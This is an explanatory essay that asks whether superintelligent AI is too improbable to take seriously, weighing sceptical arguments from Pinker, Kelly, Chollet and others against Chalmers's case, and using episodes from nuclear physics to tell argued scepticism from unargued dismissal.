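# Is superintelligent AI too unlikely to worry about, and can it be dismissed without argument?

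## What is being dismissed, and what counts as an argument

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including mathematics, engineering, persuasion and the design of other AI systems. Nobody has built one. Some people in the field expect one within a few years. Many others, inside and outside the field, think superintelligence is too unlikely or too far off to deserve serious attention. They mean different things by this, and not all of them give reasons.

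Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but writers differ on whether to compare it with an average person or a trained professional, and on whether to include physical work. Two forecasts of "AGI" that are decades apart may therefore be forecasts of different things. A person can also expect AGI but doubt that anything far beyond it will follow.

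The idea of superintelligent AI is about as old as the digital computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think. He also considered machines that would outdo their makers, and *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling that prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". If it came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The main argument still used today came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call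 this recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* reproduces a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to many more readers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was more careful about timing than Good and left open whether human-level AI would take years, most of the century or longer, but he argued that superintelligence would probably follow it quickly and would be hard to control.

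### Credences, priors and the burden of proof

A credence is the degree of belief someone gives a claim, stated as a probability. The number matters because the words people use instead are vague. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, recounts that after the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, Isidor Rabi asked the more eminent Enrico Fermi what he made of it. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what a remote possibility was, and Fermi said 10 percent, which Rabi did not consider remote. The two men may have agreed about the physics, but someone who heard only "Nuts!" would have misunderstood what Fermi believed.

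A prior is the credence someone holds before examining a particular piece of evidence. Bayes's rule then says how far the evidence should move it. Write the credence as odds, and multiply the odds by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

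A credence of 1 percent in a claim means odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises those odds to 10 to 99, a credence of about 9 percent. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Good disbelieved in God but, according to Gizmodo, gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from evidence.

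To set a prior, people often look to a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that they take to resemble the present one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes growing up afraid of overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and then noticing in his twenties that many of the direst predictions had not come true. Someone who files superintelligence with those predictions will start from a low prior. Someone who files it with inventions that eminent scientists wrote off too early will start higher, and no rule of probability picks the class for them. (Nielsen himself, a physicist by training, ended up taking the risk seriously.)

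The burden of proof, finally, is the duty of one side in a dispute to give reasons until it has proved its case. Courts and debating societies need such a rule because they have to end disputes at some point. The rule doesn't determine what credence a claim deserves. If the people who predict superintelligence fail to prove their case, the probability of superintelligence might still be 5 percent or 40 percent.

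### Four things that "too unlikely" can mean

A person who says that superintelligence is too unlikely to worry about may mean that it is impossible: no machine could ever be that capable, or the notion makes no sense. They may mean that it is possible but that nobody will probably ever build it, say because the cost is too great or because governments forbid it. They may mean that it is far off. Or they may expect it to arrive and think it would do no great harm, in which case it is the harm that they find unlikely. Speakers slide between these, often within a paragraph, and a little notation helps to hold them apart. For any date T,

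P(great harm by T) = P(possible) × P(built by T, if possible) × P(great harm, if built by T)

The claim that superintelligence is impossible sets the first factor near zero. The claim that nobody will ever build it keeps the middle factor low for every T, while the claim that it is far off makes that factor low for early dates but lets it rise for later ones. The claim that it would be harmless affects only the last factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the three factors 90, 30 and 10 percent. The product is a little under 3 percent, so they may tell a friend that the whole scenario is improbable. But they think superintelligence is almost certainly possible and has nearly a one-in-three chance of arriving by their date. A friend who repeated the remark as "it can't be done" would be misreporting their view.

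Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't establish the others. The exception is a proof that superintelligence is impossible, which would also show that it will never arrive or hurt anyone. If computer chips stop getting cheaper, that is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not a reason to think physics forbids it. Good's missed date is evidence against his sense of timing, but only weak evidence against his argument that machines could design better machines. Evidence that advanced systems stay obedient would lower the expected harm without pushing the date back. If anything, companies would build obedient systems faster, because people would buy them.

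Most of what follows is about whether and when superintelligence will come. Whether it would be dangerous matters here only because a harmless superintelligence could be certain to come and still not be worth worrying about.

### Telling a reason from a remark

Argued scepticism means giving a reason to think superintelligence is improbable or far off, one that other people can check and answer. Unargued dismissal means treating it as too unlikely to consider, while giving no reason that bears on its probability. Complaints about such dismissal go back at least to around 1951, when Turing began his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* by observing that people usually accept "without question" the commonplace that you cannot make a machine think for you.

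A remark is an argument rather than a mere dismissal when it gives a reason that would be false, or at least weaker, if superintelligence were likely.

Take the claim that training a much more capable system will soon cost more than any company or state can pay. If superintelligence were likely within a few decades, that claim would probably be false, or somebody would have a way round it. So it passes, and anyone can go and look at the costs. Now take "that's science fiction". Superintelligent machines appear in novels and films whether or not engineers are about to build one, so the remark is as true in the one case as in the other. In terms of Bayes's rule it multiplies the odds by one. Szilard had a taste of this himself. He had read *The World Set Free*, a novel of 1914 in which H. G. Wells had a scientist find the way to tap atomic energy in the year 1933, and according to the American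 Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article he regarded the story as mere fiction. It was fiction. In 1933 he worked out how to do it. (One lucky novelist does not make novels a good guide to the future either.)

Remarks about the people who worry are a little trickier. "They say it to raise money" may be true, and if so it is a fair reason to give their word less weight, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. A reference class, such as the record of failed prophecies, does bear on the claim's prior probability, so citing one counts as an argument even when the speaker has looked at nothing specific to AI.

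The test applies to the remark, not the speaker. Fermi's "Nuts!" fails it, although he certainly had physical reasons for saying it. A remark can also pass the test and still be wrong. Two episodes from the history of nuclear physics show how far a reason can fall short of being sufficient.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether it might destroy the world by igniting the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei driven together hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough to continue, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller raised this worry with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical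 division. Bethe and several others found persuasive reasons why it could not happen. The army tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

Teller set out the full argument in writing the following year, with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A historian of the bomb warns on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the reasoning before the test may not have been quite the same. For the burning to spread, every newly heated region of air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists considered energy produced by the fusion of nitrogen, which they put at 17.7 million electronvolts per reaction. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. They then compared this with the energy lost through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the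 electrons around them, the electrons give it off as light and X-rays, and air is so transparent to these that the energy escapes.

The calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at the highest temperatures, which they found the least reassuring part of the result. But only a bomb far beyond any then planned could have heated a large enough volume of air, a sphere more than fifty metres in radius, to those temperatures. In a hot region that large, light on its way out would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy. The abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

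This is a good example of dismissing a catastrophe with an argument. If ignition had been likely, gains would have exceeded losses somewhere on the graph, and a physicist with a better measurement could have shown that the stated reason was false. The three men also acknowledged a distant possibility that their argument did not cover, that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory ruled out a spreading detonation in the air or the sea under any circumstances in 1979. They calculated that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans with twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

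Maciej Cegłowski opens his sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He says they could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. No such laws exist for intelligence, and neither side of the superintelligence debate has a similar calculation. Nielsen, who writes about the risk of catastrophe and not just the chance that superintelligence arrives, thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument for or against. He adds that without one, many people seem to choose their position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest".

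### What Rutherford said about moonshine

People who worry about AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prefer to tell the other episode. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". In the usual version, Szilard read this in *The Times* the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing the road.

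Rutherford gave a reason for dismissing the idea. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes it as *The Times* printed it. He was talking about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A single proton that broke up a nucleus might release much more energy than it carried, he said, but "on the average" one could not expect to gain energy in this way. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so most of the protons never break up a nucleus, but accelerating all of them takes energy. If power from protons had been a likely prospect, the energy balance would have looked different. Rutherford's remark therefore passes the test, and he was right about proton beams.

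Reports of the lecture soon left out his reason. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, describes the lecture at length but gives the warning one sentence, in which such hopes are "the merest moonshine". By 13 September, readers in New Zealand had the verdict in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded", with nothing about protons or averages. They got a dismissal without the argument he had given in Leicester. This presumably happens to a lot of sceptical arguments, including arguments about AI, so a bad version in circulation is poor evidence that no good version exists.

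Szilard's idea got around the reason without contradicting it. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and nobody needs to force it in. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could split another nucleus, and a large enough lump of the element would release energy on an industrial scale, or explode. The date of the idea is uncertain because Szilard gave two accounts. In one, it came to him straight after he read the newspaper, and in the other, after weeks of brooding in his hotel. Jardine, in *A Point of View*, finds early October more plausible, partly because Szilard remembered having a heavy cold at the time of the lecture, though she calls this surmise.

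So Rutherford dismissed every method for a reason that applied to only one. In a fuller version of the speech, printed later, he said he believed that physicists were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, but nothing about proton beams could support that "ever". This gap was visible at the time, because James Chadwick had announced the neutron the year before, and the *Nature* report calls it "a very powerful weapon of research" a few lines before the "moonshine" remark. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon. If Jenkin is right, the forecast did not reflect how likely Rutherford thought atomic energy was.

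A low credence in atomic power was reasonable in 1933 and for some years afterwards. Szilard did not know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, did not. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, and the first working chain reaction came only in December 1942. But the argument about protons could not justify a credence near zero for every method that anyone might ever think of. An AI sceptic who shows that present techniques will stall is in much the same position as Rutherford. The finding may be correct and important, but it supports a claim about those techniques and perhaps about the next several years. To conclude that superintelligent AI will never be built, the sceptic needs a further argument about techniques that nobody has invented yet.

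## The view that superintelligence is impossible or ill-defined

Rutherford's reason applied to only one technique, whereas a proof that superintelligence is impossible, or that the word is meaningless, would apply to every technique, including those not yet invented. It would set the first factor, P(possible), at or near zero, so there would be no need to argue about dates. Several people believe they have such an argument, based on the nature of intelligence, the mathematics of learning, or the complexity of the brain.

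### Intelligence as a set of tools

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that the concept of superintelligence is confused, most recently in a public dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose open letter of October 2026 quotes him. Pinker says people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", rank animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI by it, and extrapolate to a machine that knows everything. He thinks no such quantity exists. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, the question of whether a machine is more intelligent than people in general is ill-defined, because each may be better at different problems.

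The view comes naturally to someone with Pinker's background. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a sympathetic blog post about an earlier round of the argument, points to his work on regular and irregular verbs. Pinker's theory explains past-tense forms through particular mechanisms, with a speaker applying a rule to produce "walked" and retrieving "went" from memory. A general quantity of intelligence would add nothing to that explanation.

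Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gives the argument at greater length. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody thinks it is smarter than a human overall. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He separately claims that minds face trade-offs, as all engineered things do, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He expects AI systems to beat people in many dimensions, but no single system to beat them in all. He points out that after two hundred years of industrial revolution, no single machine can outdo an average person at everything physical.

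François Chollet, who wrote a standard textbook on deep learning, published his version the same year. Mind Matters (2018) cites the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while Chollet's website gives it the milder title "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Crivello reproduces his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet writes that intelligence is "situational" and that the brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture as a whole. He argues that people are currently limited more by their environment than by their brains, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more.

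Chollet also objected that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. A defender might reply that culture is the strongest part of Chollet's case, and that chimpanzees have very little of it. But chimpanzees had the same planet to work with, and they have so little culture largely because their brains differ from ours. Further improvements in brains might bring smaller gains, but that wouldn't make such improvements impossible.

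### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies arguments against superintelligence by arguing that machines will never be larger than humans. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The paper argues that because there are infinitely many such measures, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. Two of its other arguments are that engineers can never surpass the human body in size because biologists don't understand how it grows, and that a machine together with a human will always be larger than the machine alone.

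The joke works because there really is no single measure of size. Whether a snake is larger than a dog may have no good answer. But a cruise ship, in Alexander's example, is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. Write a system's abilities as a list of scores, one for each of n cognitive tasks:

a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Suppose we rank system A above system B only if A scores higher on every task. This gives a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked, probably including Kelly's parrot and dolphin. But when one system does score higher on every task, we can rank the two without a common scale or a decision about how much each task counts. A superintelligence need only outperform the best humans by a wide margin on nearly every task. "Nearly every" is vague in borderline cases, but no vaguer than most useful terms.

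*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) offers a more careful version of the case against a single scale of intelligence. Suppose one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Another formula, about as plausible, will give a very different number, and no fact about nature makes either one correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman and subhuman abilities in the same system and occasional mistakes that few people would make. They don't infer that superintelligence is impossible, and one of their conclusions is awkward for sceptics. If AI is strange, a silly error does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Humans have blind spots too, and are much worse than dolphins at echolocation. The same reasoning should make enthusiasts more cautious about inferring broad ability from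 a high IQ test score.

Kelly's remaining claim, about trade-offs, is empirical and could be true. Trade-offs are unavoidable when resources are fixed. A library with limited shelving must give up chemistry books to make room for history, but a library ten times the size can have more of both. The human brain's capacity is roughly fixed, whereas a data centre can be expanded. Designers can also combine specialised parts in one system, as Kelly himself expects when he writes of "societies of mind". Alexander accepts that present systems are uneven, but argues that if they keep improving, even their weakest abilities will eventually surpass ours. His argument depends heavily on continued improvement, but whether progress will continue is a separate question from whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information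 Technology Policy, also finds Kelly unconvincing and calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will surpass ours eventually, though not imminently.

Garfinkel and his co-authors show that the lack of a single scale of intelligence does not imply that nothing can exceed us. Unlike cruise ships, though, superintelligence is something nobody has seen, and the parody gives no positive reason to think that anyone can build it.

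### What the single factor measures

If a language model's abilities were separate, its score in mathematics would be little help in predicting its score in common-sense reasoning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compiles results that can be used to check this. It covers 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trains by the same recipe at different sizes. The eight benchmarks, or standard tests, cover general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and performance in several languages.

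They used principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with eight axes, one for each benchmark, so that the 77 models form a cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The second is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each model's score on each benchmark is then approximately a weighted sum of its positions along these directions:

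score of model m on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ₘ + γᵢ₂S₂ₘ + γᵢ₃S₃ₘ

Here S₁ₘ is the model's position along the first component, and γᵢ₁ is the weight of that component in benchmark i. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, compared with the eighth or so expected if the eight abilities were unrelated and varied equally. The first three components together accounted for about 97 percent.

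The first component is a weighted average of all eight scores, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Within each family, each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adds about the same amount of general capability. Other researchers they cite found a similar pattern on other collections of tests. Ilić attributed 85 percent of performance to one factor, while Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to reach 82 percent.

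Alexander cites the result against Pinker, but he claims more than the paper establishes when he says that the factor explains about 80 percent of the variance "on any benchmark". The figure is for all eight benchmarks combined. If all eight were equally variable, the factor could explain 90 percent of the variance on seven of them and only 10 percent on the eighth, and the overall figure would still be 80 percent.

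The obvious explanation for why the scores rise together is a common cause, since the models in the study differ enormously in how much training they received. Similarly, if you measure the reading, running speed and shoe size of children between five and sixteen, one component will account for most of the variation. That component will mostly be age, and nobody would conclude that a single faculty determines both reading ability and shoe size. The finding is therefore compatible with Pinker's view that a mind is a collection of mechanisms. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a collection of mechanisms can't get better in general, because these collections did, and their improvement was predictable from compute.

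The factor also does not place humans on the scale or show that the trend will continue past them. Ruan and colleagues warn that this type of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

Kelly's argument about animals is only slightly stronger than the one about models. He wrote in 2017 that science has no evidence for ranking animals by intelligence. Alexander points to studies that found a general factor of intelligence across primate species, and to similar work on birds and rats. A correlation among primates can't show whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot, but it does show that some animals do better than others on a wide range of tests.

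### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The most ambitious formal argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues. They claim to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, so any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could finish.

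The set-up, as Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates it, gives an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia idealised working conditions. If she cannot succeed, the reasoning goes, then real engineers cannot either. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a human did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves suitably a little more often than a random guesser would:

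Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that suit situation s, so the fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess is suitable. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, and it may shrink as n, the size of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. She may also fail most of the time, provided that her chance of success shrinks no faster than that. The theorem is striking because it shows that no tractable procedure can meet even these weak requirements.

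The proof shows that Dr Ingenia's method would solve a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The solver gets examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a working method, she could feed it the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would be none. Her method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle, so she can't have such a method.

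Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the puzzle's examples, which need not resemble anything a human does. Van Rooij and her colleagues have proved only that no procedure can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

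He shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to a different task. Nothing in the mathematics refers to humans, so one can replace human behaviour with the classification of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but computers have done it well since 2012. It would also show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

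Real human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the first to do well on ImageNet, have biases that suit natural images. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for scholars of language, reports that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and inductive biases are such assumptions.

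Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, a person with pencil and paper can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no amount of data will let a machine predict the result without the key. But no human onlooker could predict it either, so the machine's failure would be little evidence that machines can't reach human-level ability. A serious repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and then a proof that the distribution of human-like behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this style of proof can succeed, but he adds that he hasn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour may yet turn out to be intractable to learn, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

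### Must a machine model the brain?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. The parts of such a system change, their interactions depend on the context, and the system's past behaviour is not a reliable sample of its future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough to reproduce what they do, and that computers can only run mathematical models. They conclude that no computer will ever match human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

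Much of this is reasonable. Nobody can write equations that predict what a given person will say next Tuesday, and perhaps nobody ever will. But it is doubtful that being unable to model the brain means being unable to match what it does. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather two months ahead, but they can simulate weather that behaves like the real thing. A machine might also reach the same results by other means. Kelly himself gives the standard example that engineers learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that exists nowhere in biology. He thinks that only something like living tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed, so he expects silicon minds to be alien, but he considers this their main strength.

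Landgrebe and Smith could answer that an intelligent machine would need a model of the world it acts in, which is itself a complex system. But people have no accurate model of the world either. They get by on rough approximations and correct them as they go. To rule out superintelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something that brains do with such approximations that machines never could.

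### Chalmers's case that it is possible

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the positive case with unusual care. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, complained on the site of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define these terms in a talk. The published paper defines all of them.) The argument runs:

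1. Unless a defeater intervenes, someone will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.

It follows that there will be superintelligence unless a defeater, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

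He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it faster.

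Philosophers have resisted the first premise for decades. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some truths unproved, and J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from this that the human mind can do things no computer can. Penrose attributed the difference to quantum processes in the brain. Chalmers rejects the argument, but says it wouldn't matter much if Penrose were right, because engineers could then build a machine that used the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a mind might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands them. He takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical, which nobody could build or imitate, helps to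 drive the brain. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this strong form of it, but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

For the second premise, Chalmers asks whether people will be able to easily improve the method that first produces AI. Brain emulation might be hard to improve, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would very probably be easy to improve. An opponent could still hold that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence. Kelly more or less raises this possibility when he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

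It would be an odd coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible, since human brains have to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal and run on what a person can eat. A computer can fill a warehouse. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors work at the speed of light. These figures don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster, because a processor cycle is not a thought and the brain does a vast number of things at once. A computer can also be copied, whereas every human expert has to learn from infancy.

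Chalmers's definitions of intelligence don't include speed or the number of copies, but both would matter a good deal in practice. An AI no cleverer than the best human engineer but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owners could run many copies of it. Someone who thinks humans are at the maximum has to explain why neither these advantages nor better designs would allow AI to surpass us.

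The third premise is Good's argument in stricter form. Its most crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying this thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist the step to superintelligence. Diminishing returns could make the thesis false. If so, machines might still become somewhat cleverer than any human, but progress towards anything far cleverer would be slow or would stop.

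Chalmers also anticipated the objection that intelligence is not one thing. He says his argument doesn't require it to be, as long as some capacity G improves the ability to build systems with more of G, and G brings with it another capacity H that people care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H scientific reasoning. He leaves open whether the two go together in machines, but the findings of Ruan and colleagues are some evidence that capacities of this kind do.

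### Omniscience and superintelligence

Pinker's letter equates superintelligence with "perfect omniscience", and the objections to an omniscient machine are decisive. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists dozens of relevant theorems. No program can tell, for every program it might be given, whether that program will eventually stop. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Physics also limits what any device can infer about the world it belongs to. Kelly adds the practical point that without a collider, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.

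These limits apply to people too. No human can solve the halting problem, and human physicists need the collider as much as a machine would. The theorems don't show that human intelligence is anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion even though they can't play perfectly.

Other arguments would rule out superintelligence if they were sound. One is that high performance depends on a non-physical ingredient in the mind that nobody can reproduce. Another is that a law caps intelligence at or just above the human level, or that a trade-off limits it so strictly that no amount of hardware could overcome it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out superintelligence in anything that runs on a computer. The theorem of van Rooij and her colleagues, even if its proof were repaired, would rule out only the approach of learning from human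 examples, and not brain emulation, artificial evolution or machines that learn from their own trial and error.

To put P(possible) near zero, someone has to be nearly certain that at least one of these arguments is sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 5 percent chance to each of the four that would rule out superintelligence: the non-physical ingredient, the human maximum, the strict trade-off and the limit on computers. Then the chance that at least one is right is at most 20 percent, so P(possible) is at least 80 percent as far as these arguments go.

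## The view that nobody knows how to build it

A sceptic can grant that superintelligence is possible and still say that nobody has a method for building it. This objection doesn't change P(possible), but it lowers the next factor, the chance that someone builds superintelligence by a given date. How much it lowers that chance depends on what is missing and how long people will take to find it.

In September 2026 several employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines. They may not be possible, he says, and if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations" away from them. Making large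 language models (LLMs) bigger will not be nearly enough. He also rejects the appeal to recursive self-improvement, which he calls a "rhetorical crutch" for avoiding the technical details. (METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI's help with the research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays its warning that the measure favours easily checked tasks.)

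The claim about missing innovations is an argument, but the fairy-tale remark is no more an argument than "that's science fiction". Newport names none of the innovations in the essay, so nobody can track which ones have been made.

In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (late 2025), Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker expects anyone to clone one. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about LLMs replied in the comments that the talk would be perfectly sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take fifteen years rather than five. I think the researcher is right about the analogy, which works only because nobody is seriously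 trying to clone one. But people can try hard without having a method that works, as alchemists did when they spent fortunes on turning lead into gold.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). He has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text lacks the model of the physical world that an infant acquires by watching and handling things, and his own research aims to give AI such a model.

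The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which he says was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger models and more training data. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools. These are ordinary programs that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters and checkers, and companies now attach them to their models. Marcus has long recommended such hybrids and counts the result as a vindication, perhaps rightly. But a forecast has to cover whatever companies build, and if they are already building hybrids, they have already added one of the missing ingredients.

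All three men are mainly talking about LLMs, much as Rutherford was talking about protons. Newport himself insists that AI includes more than LLMs, such as the systems that drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins.

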